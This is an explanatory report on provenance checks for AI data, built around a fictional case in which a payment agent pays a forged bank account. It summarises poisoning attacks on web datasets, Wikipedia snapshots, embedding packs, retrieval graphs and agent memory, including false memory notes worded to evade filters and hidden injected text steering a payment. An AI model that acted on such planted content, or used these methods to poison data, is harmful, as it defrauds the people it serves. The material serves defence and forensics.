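### How web datasets became easy to poison

Many image datasets for training AI models consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the dataset's release. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anybody can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer saw one image and later users receive another.

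In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, and the same share of the COYO-700M dataset. To test what an attacker could do, researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Because they needed images with suitable captions, they chose these 1,000 from domains that would have cost up to $1,000 in total. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

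They also looked for past attacks on a smaller dataset, CC3M, for which they had the original images. They searched for domains where both the images and the registration had changed, and found three. One belonged to a reseller whose site returned an advertisement for every image. The other two still had their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images. A reviewer can likewise combine a digest mismatch with the source's history.

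The researchers' other attack, frontrunning, uses the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia published a snapshot of its articles twice a month, copying them in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore insert a false statement into an article just before it was copied. The statement would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. They noted that bans and limits on editing speed would probably reduce the figure.

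A digest of the Wikipedia snapshot doesn't expose frontrunning because Wikipedia would calculate the digest after the false edit. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would work better. Of the edits that somebody eventually reversed, about half disappeared within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day hold would leave only about 10% of them. These figures exclude edits that nobody ever noticed.

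### Why a digest check rejects good images

To prevent split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a SHA-256 digest of every image and that users discard any image that doesn't match. They tested the cost of this on CC3M:

| Images in CC3M | Number |
|---|---|
| In the 2018 download | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with the same digest | 1.1 million |

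The check would therefore reject 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online. The researchers found no attack on this dataset, so nearly all of these changes were probably harmless. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images, which changes the digest. Comparing perceptual fingerprints instead would accept more of the images, but an attacker could adjust a poisoned image until its fingerprint matched the original's.

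Strict checks are more practical for payments than for model training, because a company that receives one contract with the wrong digest can phone the supplier, while someone training a model can't investigate 1.8 million images.

Some publishers have since adopted the proposal. By the time the researchers revised their paper, CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets had SHA-256 digests of their images. LAION's earlier hashes covered only the web addresses and captions, which stay the same when an attacker buys a domain and replaces its images. The researchers also added a digest-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to domains they had bought for the study.

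Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, still had no digests. Published digests also help only if download scripts check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, had digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

### When the contract was already false

In another version of the payment case, a forger changes the account number in the contract before the company receives it in June 2024. The recorder hashes the forged PDF when it arrives, so every later check succeeds. The digests match, the offsets lead to the right clause, and the timestamp and anchor are valid. If the company downloaded the contract from a shared folder that the forger controls, a fresh copy will contain the same false number.

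According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI supply chains (2025), checksums, hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and don't cover changes made before publication. The company therefore needs evidence from outside its own record.

A signed original is the most direct evidence, as long as the forger doesn't have the supplier's signing key. The company has to get the supplier's public key through a separate route, because a forger could send a false key in the same email as the false contract. It also has to reject unsigned contracts from suppliers that normally sign them, or the forger can remove the signature.

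A second source can reveal the forgery even without a signature. The company could compare the account number with the one used for earlier successful payments, or call the supplier on a phone number it already had. In the original case, the account number in the row differed from the one in the contract passage and the summary. Ordinary code could have compared them and held the payment until somebody resolved the difference.

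The two sources must be independent. If the nightly job took the account number in the summary from a forged contract, the two will agree, but both will be wrong. The provenance graph can show this shared origin. Web data has a similar problem. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. But if all those sites copied the pair from one page, the attacker only had to change that page.

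The company could also hold new bank details for, say, five working days before accepting them, and write to its existing contact at the supplier in the meantime. Like the Wikipedia delay, this works only if somebody looks for errors during the wait. It would also delay payments to suppliers that really have changed banks, so a company might apply it only to payments above a certain amount.

A reviewer can also check the source's history. They might find that the sender's domain changed hands last month, that the PDF's creation date is later than the signatures on it, or that the new bank details arrived just before an unusually large invoice. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so it is a better reason to investigate the document than to reject it automatically. A careful forger can also set a false creation date.

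Testing data before use catches different problems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems and scanning it for malicious content before moving it to internal ones. The centre added this advice in March 2026, according to its summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). A scan might find an instruction hidden in white text, but it cannot reveal that an ordinary-looking account number belongs to a thief.

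In TrustRAG, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, a committee of experts scores each document before an AI system can retrieve it, and cryptographic proofs protect the scores from later changes. The researchers state that a high score means the committee approved a document, not that the document is true. Detecting the forged contract would depend on whether any of the experts had another source for the account number.

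### Official guidance on AI data

Joint guidance issued in May 2025 by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping data provenance in a signed, append-only database (NSA, 2025). Whoever ingests a dataset should sign it at that point, and whoever revises it later should sign the revision. Each lasting change should be added as a new entry that documents the change, so that the earlier version remains available.

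For web datasets, the guidance largely adopts the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, including the digest check on download. Publishers should also periodically download the data again and remove or flag any item that has changed. If the provenance database fails its certificate check before a training run, the operator should stop the run and audit the database. A company could similarly suspend its payment agent's payments whenever the document store fails a check.

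According to the NSA, the signed database helps ensure that no single party can change data unnoticed. This is true only if no single party controls both the database and its signing keys, so a company that holds both also needs an outside anchor.

The guidance also uses the speed of a change to help tell attacks from ordinary change. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, meaning that the input data has moved away from the data the model was trained on, while abrupt changes suggest an attack. This rule suits large datasets better than individual payments, because one false account number barely affects any statistic and a legitimate change of bank is as abrupt as a fraudulent one.

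### Newer guidance on agents

The 2025 guidance mainly concerns data for training models. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that agents consider how trustworthy each data source is. Logs should record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and operators should confirm the critical parts of its output against multiple sources. If the company had followed that last recommendation, it would have checked the account number before the payment.

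The guidance also recommends integrity and freshness checks on messages. A freshness check prevents someone from reusing an old, genuine message, such as a supplier's confirmation of an account it has since closed. The signature on such a message would still be valid, so an integrity check alone would accept it.

One of its scenarios resembles the payment case. An attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and gains the agent's access, which is broad enough to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity. Comparing the contracts with their ingestion digests would still expose the changes, provided the agent had no access to the digests.

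Letting an agent judge how far to trust its sources is somewhat risky, because a document can contain text that labels it official, and a language model may accept this as true. It is safer for ordinary software to assign each source a trust level and enforce rules such as "never take a new account number from an email".

In October 2026, NIST was still developing more detailed rules. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* will adapt its general security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. ("Super intelligence" is the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to define the scope, retention and provenance of what their agents keep in memory.

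NIST, the NSA and CISA also published ten practices for handling agent incidents on 16 October 2026. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. If hidden text in the contract had told the payment agent to use account 55120846, the payment would not count mainly as a control incident, though it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The company would need a snapshot of the contract that still contained the hidden text to classify the payment correctly.

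## Detecting tampering with enriched data

A reviewer who doubts the contract can ask the supplier for its copy. The supplier summary has no outside copy, because the company's own nightly job wrote it at 02:00 on 3 March. The reviewer can only go back to the documents the job read and work out how the job processed them. The record of a derived item therefore has to link the digest of the output to the digests of the inputs, the version of the code or model, and the settings.

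### Records for the summary and the risk score

For the summary, a full record might look like this:

```
OUTPUT        summary of S-104, digest 62aa…, text in payload 5529
inputs        14 documents in this order (full list in payload 5528)
               1  contract, version 2          text 09be…
               2  letter of 20 May 2024        text c1d8…
               …
              14  email of 11 February 2026    text 77f0…
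skipped       none
code          nightly job 2.6 (3a95…)
model         model S 2026-01, weights be20…
instructions  8e14…
settings      temperature 0, seed 1, batch size 8
finished      3 March 2026 02:00
signature     nightly job's key, over all the lines above
```

The job signs all the lines together. If it signed the output and the input list separately, someone could pair a genuine summary with the genuine input list from another night. The list keeps the documents in the order the language model received them, because changing the order may change the summary.

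The company can record much less about the risk score:

```
OUTPUT        risk score for S-104, response 77120, digest d5b6…
request       get_risk(S-104), digest 0e6b…
inputs        unknown, held by the risk service
code, model   unknown
settings      unknown
received      3 March 2026 14:31:03
signature     none from the risk service
```

The request contained only the supplier's ID. Unless the service had the new account number from another source, a low score was no evidence that the account was safe. The company could ask the firm that runs the service to sign each response together with the model version and a digest of the data behind the score. The company couldn't check the digest itself, but an auditor with access to the firm's data could, and could detect if the firm later substituted other data.

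### Three separate checks

| Question | What it takes | Summary | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output unchanged since the software made it? | A digest | Hash the stored text and compare it with 62aa… | Hash the saved response and compare it with d5b6… |
| Did the stated inputs produce it? | Recomputation | Run the job again on the same 14 documents | Only the risk service can do this |
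| Is it faithful to the inputs? | Judgement | Read it against the documents | Someone with the firm's data has to assess it |

An item that passes one check can still fail another. If a clerk adds a sentence to the stored summary, the summary no longer matches its recorded digest. If someone changes the job so that it reads a forged letter but records the genuine letter's digest, the summary's digest still matches, and only a rerun can expose the swap. If the model summarized a letter incorrectly, the digest matches and a rerun may well repeat the mistake, so somebody has to compare the summary with the letter.

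For ordinary code, such as a program that copies the invoice total into a field, the second check is exact. The reviewer reruns the same version on the same input and compares digests. This comparison often fails for language models.

### Outputs that nobody can reproduce exactly

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which a model adds numbers depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine processes together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and this changes the rest of the text.

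A model's results can vary between runs even when its settings are fixed. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, expected temperature zero and a fixed seed to make their runs comparable. Across identical runs of one model, about 32 of 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse, although the total score barely changed.

The model can also change without notice. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) used a model through an online service. On 10 September 2026, the provider began serving a newer model under the same name. A record with only that name would not have shown the switch.

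If a rerun of the nightly job gives different wording, the reviewer can run it more times and look for the disputed statement. If the job would produce that statement in at least 20% of runs, the chance that 20 independent reruns all omit it is at most 0.8^20, or about 1%. A statement that never reappears deserves investigation, though it could still be a rare but genuine output. The original text also has to be stored, because reruns may not reproduce it.

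### Judging whether a summary is faithful

Automated checks of meaning do not reliably detect small factual changes. One common tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies one text as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards another. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested one as a screen for updates that silently changed a fact. It scored 0.18, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because it classified a near-copy with one changed fact as supporting the original.

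In the main batch of He's experiments, an NLI model compared each sentence of an answer with the evidence it cited. The model never found a contradiction, but the system withheld its answer to 76% of queries because the model couldn't confirm at least one sentence.

A language model did better as a judge. Its verdicts matched a strict scoring rule on 50 of 58 explanatory answers, but matched the human author's on only 10 of 14. For the supplier summary, ordinary code could look up every account number, amount and date in the 14 documents, and a person could check the remaining statements against their sources.

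### Vectors that don't match their text

An embedding is also enriched data, but nobody can tell by reading it whether it accurately represents the text. If an insider replaces the embedding of a clause that requires written confirmation of new bank accounts, the clause's text and digest stay the same, but the agent's search no longer finds the clause.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study this problem in knowledge packs, which are signed bundles of text and precomputed vectors for devices that work offline. Publishers include the vectors because small computers compute them slowly. In the researchers' earlier work, a Raspberry Pi 5 took about 29 minutes to process 950 passages. The signature shows who published the pack and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the vectors encode the text. A dishonest insider can therefore sign a pack that pairs harmless text with vectors that steer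 the search.

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes signing each vector together with a digest of its source text and the name of the model. This exposes later changes, but not a false vector that the signer attached at the start.

To check a vector for tampering, the device embeds the text again, using a model and settings it already trusts, and compares the result with the vector in the pack. Because of rounding, the two rarely match exactly, so the obvious solution is to accept vectors that are close enough.

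### Why any tolerance gives an attacker room

A search ranks passages by the angle between their vectors and the query's vector, smallest first. Suppose the right clause is at 30° and its closest competitor is at 35°, a margin of 5°. If the check allows a deviation of 8°, an attacker can turn the competitor's vector to within 27° of the query, which moves it into first place. If the check allows only 2.6°, the competitor can get no closer than 32.4° and stays second.

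Feretzakis and Papaspyridis turn this into a rule they call the margin law:

```
margin = angle to closest competitor − angle to right passage
share of queries exposed = share with margin < arccos(τ)
```

Here τ is the lowest cosine similarity that the check accepts between the supplied vector and the recomputed one. A company can work out its exposure from honest vectors and a list of typical queries, without staging an attack. These are the results for two embedding models on questions about a set of 950 passages:

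| Lowest accepted similarity | Allowed angle | Exposed, BGE-M3 | Exposed, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

The second row allows for rounding differences between two types of processor. The last row uses the tolerance needed to accept nearly all untampered MiniLM vectors that a device computed with faster 8-bit arithmetic.

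The percentages cover only questions for which the right passage originally came first, and they treat each question as a separate attack. An attacker who doesn't know the user's exact wording succeeds less often, with 81% and 44% of questions exposed at the loosest tolerance. Across five document collections, rounding alone exposed up to 5.5% of queries, but most of those involved exact duplicates, where a swap does no harm. Without the duplicates, the highest figure was 1.2%.

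To measure the harm, the researchers put 100 questions to a language model running on a Raspberry Pi and added a note stating that the requested information wasn't available. With the loosest tolerance, they could choose a vector that put the note into the context for 94% of questions. Correct answers fell from 75% to 39%, and refusals rose from 13% to 50%. At a tolerance of 0.999, the note entered the context for only 2% of questions, and correct answers fell by one percentage point. Bringing an unrelated note into the context requires turning the vector much further than promoting a passage that already ranks second.

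### Checking compressed vectors

Vector databases usually compress their vectors, which makes tolerances even less useful because the check has to allow for compression error as well as rounding. The wider tolerance left 2% to 15% of queries exposed at 8 bits per number, 55% to 89% at 4 bits, and practically all of them with the two strongest forms of compression.

The researchers also attacked a compressed index of 57,638 documents, built with the widely used search library FAISS. They altered one vector for each of 60 queries. All 60 alterations passed the tolerance check, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the queries.

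Their remedy takes advantage of the compression. An 8-bit format divides the range of each number into 256 levels and stores only the level. Two honest computers whose results differ in the seventh decimal place nearly always get the same level, so a verifier can do the following:

1. Recompute the vector from the text and compress it with a trusted codebook, the table that defines the levels.
2. Compare each stored level with its own. Accept a neighbouring level only if its own result lies almost exactly on the boundary between the two.
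3. Replace the accepted levels with its own, so that whoever wrote the vector has no choice left.

The comparison accepted every unaltered vector in the samples on three types of computer and caught all 60 altered ones. It also preserves the evidence of tampering that investigators need to know whom to investigate. Searches would be just as safe if the verifier overwrote every vector without comparing it, but that evidence would be lost.

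The verifier needs the model revision, tokeniser (the program that splits text into units for the model), truncation length and other embedding settings. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend putting these in the signed manifest, along with digests of the codebook and configuration. The verifier should never take the codebook from the party whose vectors it is checking.

Recomputing the embeddings takes the most computation. With the smaller MiniLM model, the Raspberry Pi processed 1,745 passages in 73 seconds, or 42 seconds with 8-bit arithmetic. Checking eight passages a second slowed a language model running at the same time by 23% to 31%. Checking at full speed slowed it by 64% to 74%, so a small device should do this when idle. An Apple M2 laptop took less than five minutes to process all 57,638 documents.

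The experiments covered two embedding models, English text and simple indexes. The check doesn't cover the graph of links between vectors that many large databases add to their indexes. Both researchers work for a company that sells software in this area, but they have published their code and data.

### Blocked documents that still reached the prompt

A study by He shows what happens when a check covers the original documents but not the data that software derives from them. The study used LightRAG, a retrieval system, on official guidance on UK building regulations. LightRAG stores chunks of the documents and has a language model build a graph of the things mentioned in them. The model writes a short description of each thing and relationship, and the system puts both chunks and descriptions into the prompt.

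A manifest listed the approved documents with their SHA-256 digests. During retrieval, a filter pushed chunks from any other document so far down the ranking that they dropped out of the prompt. When an attacker planted documents with false values, the filter raised the share of correct answers to the targeted questions from 42% to 86% and cut the share that gave the attacker's value from 15.7% to 2.3%.

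He then tested the filter on a genuine 2026 amendment, using 20 questions that depended on it:

| Amendment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Not in the system | 3 of 20 |
| In the system but not in the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the system and in the manifest | 16 of 20 |

The filter should have made the second row resemble the first. For 16 of the questions, the amendment had distinctive wording that He could look for in the prompt. That wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of them and never in the chunks. The model had written the descriptions when the amendment entered the system, and they included no record of their source document, so the filter had nothing to check.

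The leak helped here because the amendment was genuine, but false content can take the same route. In the attacks that succeeded despite the filter, the answers cited no planted chunk. He captured the full prompts for two such questions, three times each, and found the false claim in the graph descriptions every time. This is a small test of one system, but any system that filters only chunks could have the same gap.

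A company can close this gap by checking documents against the manifest before the software derives anything from them. If a document later loses its approval, the company also has to find every summary, description and embedding made from it, which requires a list of the inputs used to make each one.

### Derived items inherit the standing of their sources

The rule that follows is that processing an item must not raise its standing. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, state it for individual claims:

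```
standing(claim) ≤ lowest standing among the sources that support it
```

The trust scale has six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If a summary takes the payment terms from the signed contract and a phone number from an unsolicited email, the phone number ranks only as external. If nobody can tell which document a claim came from, the software should keep all the possible sources and give the claim the lowest level among them. A claim can rise only through a recorded approval for the same person, target and type of action, so a manager's approval of one supplier's phone number wouldn't cover another supplier's.

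Standing limits what a claim can authorise. In the system, external content can support reading, but a purchase needs something the user has confirmed. Ordinary code enforces this using labels that the language model can't edit. No unauthorised high-risk action passed in the tests, but this result depends on the platform labelling every source correctly.

*MemLineage* (2026) combines a similar rule with signed memory entries, a Merkle log and a graph showing which entries were derived from which. It refuses sensitive actions if the supporting context includes an entry that derives strongly enough from an outside source. An algorithm estimates the strength of each link, so a wrong estimate could allow a sensitive action based on an outside claim.

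### Memories that lose their sources

Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes that software writes during one task and adds to the context in later ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats each note's source, time and transformation as part of its provenance, which every later step should preserve. The survey of 435 works found more research on collecting and retrieving memories than on governing them.

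A model often drops the sources when it condenses a conversation into notes. A stranger's email might ask the company to stop confirming supplier S-104's bank details by phone, and the note might read "The user prefers no phone confirmation for S-104". The agent would then treat the stranger's request as the user's wish.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested this with seven ways of writing memories and seven models. They gave each of the 49 combinations claims from sources that couldn't authorise the action in question. In 48 of them, at least some notes implied more authority than the source had, and the other stored none of the claims. On average, the systems kept 26% of the claims and overstated the authority of about two-thirds of those.

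Labelling each note with its source's authority reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. The agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

A note can also be worded more confidently than the remark it records. In tests reported in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), two memory products turned tentative remarks about a person's access rights into statements of fact. Agents generally acted on the confident wording, whatever source the note named. Tagging notes "unverified" helped only partly. Three models made no wrong decisions when they could also check a reliable directory, but these were small, constructed tests.

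Ordinary bugs can remove provenance too. Jayaram and colleagues describe a library, used in IBM products, that merges lessons from past runs into guidelines and records how many lessons each guideline came from. An early version copied only a fixed list of fields and silently dropped these counts. Another bug counted some lessons twice. The library now checks the total, so if it merges 290 lessons into 191 guidelines, the counts must add up to 290.

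### One source that looks like several

Even a correct count can mislead if the same source reappears in different words. Suppose an agent reads a false account number in an email, writes a note about it, retrieves the note the next day and writes another. After a week, several notes contain the same false number, all derived from one email.

In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this on 190 questions in four memory systems. They stored an outdated claim and had the system retrieve it six times. When the system only read the claim, its weighted share of the search results stayed at about 0.39. When the system also wrote a new note each time, the claim's share rose to 0.93. They then added a verified correction, but the old claim still had a share of about 0.65 after 30 more searches. Accuracy was between 64% and 68%, compared with 98% without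 the extra notes.

The proposed remedy gives every note the family ID of its original source and lets only one note per family into the context. It also removes notes that a verified correction has replaced and tells the model to prefer the correction. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with one model and from 78.2% to 91.6% with another.

Family IDs alone don't explain the gain. Without the verified correction in the context, accuracy with the filters was only 63.7%, because they removed old claims without supplying the right answer. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full method reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The benchmark supplied the family IDs, but a company would have to record them itself.

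The problem also affects shared memories and web searches. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that the form of a second source affected whether a claim entered a shared memory more than the claim's truth did. *EchoSpec* (2026) cites evidence that research agents treat paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent sources.

### Proof that a remembered step took place

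Some memories concern the agent's own actions, such as "I have already confirmed the new account for S-104". If an attacker plants this note, the agent may skip the confirmation. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, propose checking such notes against a separate log that only the code carrying out the actions can write to. Each entry has a keyed digest:

```
m(i) = HMAC(key, action ‖ subject ‖ step number ‖ m(i−1))
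```

When the agent tries to skip a safety step, the software verifies the chain and looks for an entry with the same action and subject. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise, the software carries out the step, whatever the memory contains.

Rahman and Kim tested this with three models and three tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. They worded the false notes to avoid an existing filter for suspicious phrases. Without a defence, the notes succeeded in 98% of trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and in 44% with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. With the log, the notes never succeeded in 300 trials per model, and the check always let agents skip steps that had really taken place.

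Signing the memories gave no protection because the attacker in these tests controlled a plugin with permission to write them, so the plugin's false notes had valid signatures. Repeating every safety step stopped all the attacks but lost the benefit of remembering those steps.

Checking a log of 1,000 entries took 1.46 milliseconds, about 0.12% of the time one model call takes. The time grows with the log, reaching 150 milliseconds at 100,000 entries, unless the software records how much of the chain it has already checked.

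The log protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, and anyone who obtains the key can forge entries. Entries also never expire. If the company confirmed S-104's account in January and someone changed it on 2 March, an entry with only the supplier's ID would let the agent skip confirming the new account. The company could prevent this by using the supplier's ID and account number together as the subject, so that 55120846 would need its own confirmation.

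## Reconstructing a decision after an incident

The supplier complains on 10 March, a week after the payment. The reviewer works through the evidence in this order:

1. Preserve copies of everything that might change.
2. Verify the provenance record itself.
3. Walk back from the payment to each item and its source.
4. Check each item's digests, offset and times.
5. Replay the decision to see which items affected it.
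6. State what remains unknown.

Investigators preserve the evidence first because testing a live system can overwrite it. They then turn to the record before the items because the record contains the digests used to check them.

### Securing the evidence

Some of the evidence may soon disappear. Kafka may already have deleted the event behind the edit of 2 March, and the nightly job overwrites the summary. The reviewer therefore suspends automatic deletion. The company withdraws the agent's permission to make payments but leaves its files unchanged.

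The reviewer then copies the provenance log, the payloads with their keys and salts, the database history, the access logs and the code. They immediately hash every copy and get a time token for the list of digests. They run all tests on a second set of copies, so a mistake can't damage the first. The document store's administrators could have edited the summary, so none of them should make the copies alone. The company also asks the bank, the risk service and the model provider to keep their records.

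Next, the reviewer checks the hash chain, the gateway's signature and the time token, and finds all three valid. The token shows that the record existed by 14:31:07 on 3 March, so nobody rewrote it after the complaint. The bank's statement independently confirms a payment of £18,400 to account 55120846.

### Checking the four items

The contract excerpt passes every check. The PDF matches its digest, extracting it again with version 4.2 of the extractor gives the recorded text, and characters 188,160 to 189,760 of that text match the recorded chunk. The supplier's copy has the same digest. The clause is intact, and it names account 20481937.

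The saved copy of the supplier row also matches its digest, so the agent did read account number 55120846. The row's history shows that user 12 saved this number on 2 March at 16:05. The supplier confirms that it never changed banks, so the number was already wrong when the agent read it.

When the reviewer formats the stored summary in the same way as the agent's software, the result doesn't match the digest of the string that the agent received at 14:31:02. The summary had the right digest when the document store checked it, straight after the nightly job finished it at 02:00 on 3 March. The saved prompt contains an extra sentence saying that the company paid this supplier's earlier invoices by instant transfer. That sentence is also missing from an earlier summary, which a clerk had the job produce at 09:15 on 2 March, and according to the bank statements it is false.

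Someone therefore added the sentence between 02:00 and 14:31:02. The reviewer can't tell whether that person changed the stored summary or the text on its way to the prompt, because the gateway copied the summary's digest from the job's record and didn't hash the text it retrieved. The store's access log doesn't identify individuals because the store's three administrators share an account.

The risk service's response matches its digest, but the reviewer can't check how the service produced it.

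### Replaying the decision

Replay means running a recorded step again, with the same inputs or with deliberate changes. The reviewer restores the exact prompt from the payload store, checks its digest, and uses the same model version, settings and tool definitions. A stand-in replaces the payment tool and only logs the request, because each replay could otherwise send the thief another £18,400.

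The reviewer first runs the unchanged prompt 20 times, then changes one item at a time and runs each version 20 times:

| Prompt | Runs that pay 55120846 | Runs that choose an instant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 20 | 19 |
| Supplier row restored to version 16 | 0 | 19 |
| Summary restored to the 02:00 text | 20 | 1 |
| Contract passage removed | 20 | 19 |
| Risk score raised to the maximum | 20 | 20 |

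With version 16 of the row, all 20 runs pay the right account. Restoring the genuine version of an altered item is more useful here than removing the item, as Faizan and Alharthi did with documents. An agent with no supplier row might stop and ask for one, which wouldn't show what it would have done with the genuine row.

The repeated runs matter because the unchanged prompt once led to an ordinary transfer. If the reviewer had run each version only once and seen an ordinary transfer after removing the contract passage, they might have concluded that the passage caused the instant transfer.

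Even 20 runs can miss a small effect. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives a bound for a related problem, in which someone secretly replaces an agent's model and the replacement passes n replay checks:

```
ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)
```

Here ε is how often the replacement could still behave differently, and α is the accepted risk of error. With α at 5%, ε is at most 14% after 20 checks, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. By the same arithmetic, if removing the contract passage never changes the account in 20 independent runs, removing it could still change the account in up to 14% of runs.

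The number of runs a reviewer needs also depends on the model. In 15,120 comparisons across nine models from seven providers, Zhou found that the repeatability of outputs varied by a factor of 5.8.

These replays test only the last step. The agent's earlier steps stay as they were, so the replays can't show whether the summary affected which tools the agent called. To test that, the reviewer would have to replay the run from an earlier point, with a stand-in for every tool.

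### When the provider has retired the model

If the provider has withdrawn model L, nobody outside the provider can rerun the decision as it was. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids this problem if the company kept a copy of the weights and their digest.

Without the model, the reviewer can still trace the account number to the supplier row by comparing the digits, and can rerun the ordinary code, including the policy checks.

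The conclusion about the instant transfer is weaker without the original model. A newer model might choose an instant transfer only when the summary contains the false sentence. That would make the explanation more plausible, but it would be evidence about the newer model. If the newer model refused to pay, that wouldn't show that the sentence had no effect on the old one. The reviewer should therefore run the replays as soon as the copies are safe and record which model they used.

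### What happened to the payment

Someone logged in as user 12 saved a false account number on 2 March. Company policy required a second person to approve it, but the software never ran that check. The agent read the false number at 14:31:01 on 3 March and paid that account four seconds later. The false sentence in the summary led the agent to choose an instant transfer, which probably left the company no chance to recall the money.

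Both changes helped the same thief, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The reviewer lists the open questions with the evidence that might answer them:

| Open question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Did user 12 make the edit, and if so, did a false letter deceive them? | Login records, emails and an interview |
| Who added the sentence to the summary? | The administrators' own computers, and the logs of the software that builds the prompt |
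| Why did the check on new bank accounts not run? | The saved code of agent 5.3 and tools 2.2 |
| Did anyone approve the account by phone? | Phone records and witnesses |
| What data did the risk service use? | The records of the firm that runs it |

### Tracing planted text in a document store

The payment agent read only four items, so the reviewer could test each by hand. But a retrieval system may draw on millions of texts, and an attacker may have planted several that support the same false answer.

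Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics to find such texts. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

1. Retrieve the five texts most relevant to the question.
2. Ask a language model whether each text tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
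3. Set aside the texts that do, and retrieve again from the rest.
4. Stop once the model has judged five texts to be harmless.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three question-answering datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with three kinds of attack, and collected 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of texts correctly, missing at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of harmless ones. A simpler method, which asked the answering model to explain which texts it had used, missed up to a third of the planted texts.

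Attackers who knew about the system could add a sentence stating that their text would lead to the correct answer, or insert the correct answer itself. Accuracy stayed above 96% in both cases.

A wrong answer can also come from the model's own training. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues remove the planted texts and ask the question again. If the answer doesn't change, they conclude that no attack caused it. This check works only if the system has found every planted text, since any that remain could produce the same answer.

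The method depends on knowing that the reported answer is wrong. The judging model doesn't check whether the answer is true, so if a user mistakenly reported a correct answer, the system would flag the genuine documents that support it. The method also can't trace attacks that aim for random errors instead of a particular answer. It searches the current document store, so a company that investigates months later needs a snapshot of the store from the day of the decision.

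### Finding the exact words

RAGForensics flags whole texts, but the false part of a 1,600-character chunk may be a single number. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which looks for the words responsible. During normal operation, it logs the answer, the full prompt, and where each chunk starts and ends in that prompt. After a wrong answer, it searches only the chunks that the model received.

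It first tries a shortcut, which is to hide the wrong answer in the highest-ranked chunk that contains it and run the model again. If the wrong answer persists, the search narrows in stages:

1. Hide up to five chunks, one at a time, and find the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most.
2. Do the same with up to five sentences in that chunk.
3. Do the same with up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. Repeatedly halve the best phrase, keeping a half that still suppresses the wrong answer, down to a minimum of four characters.

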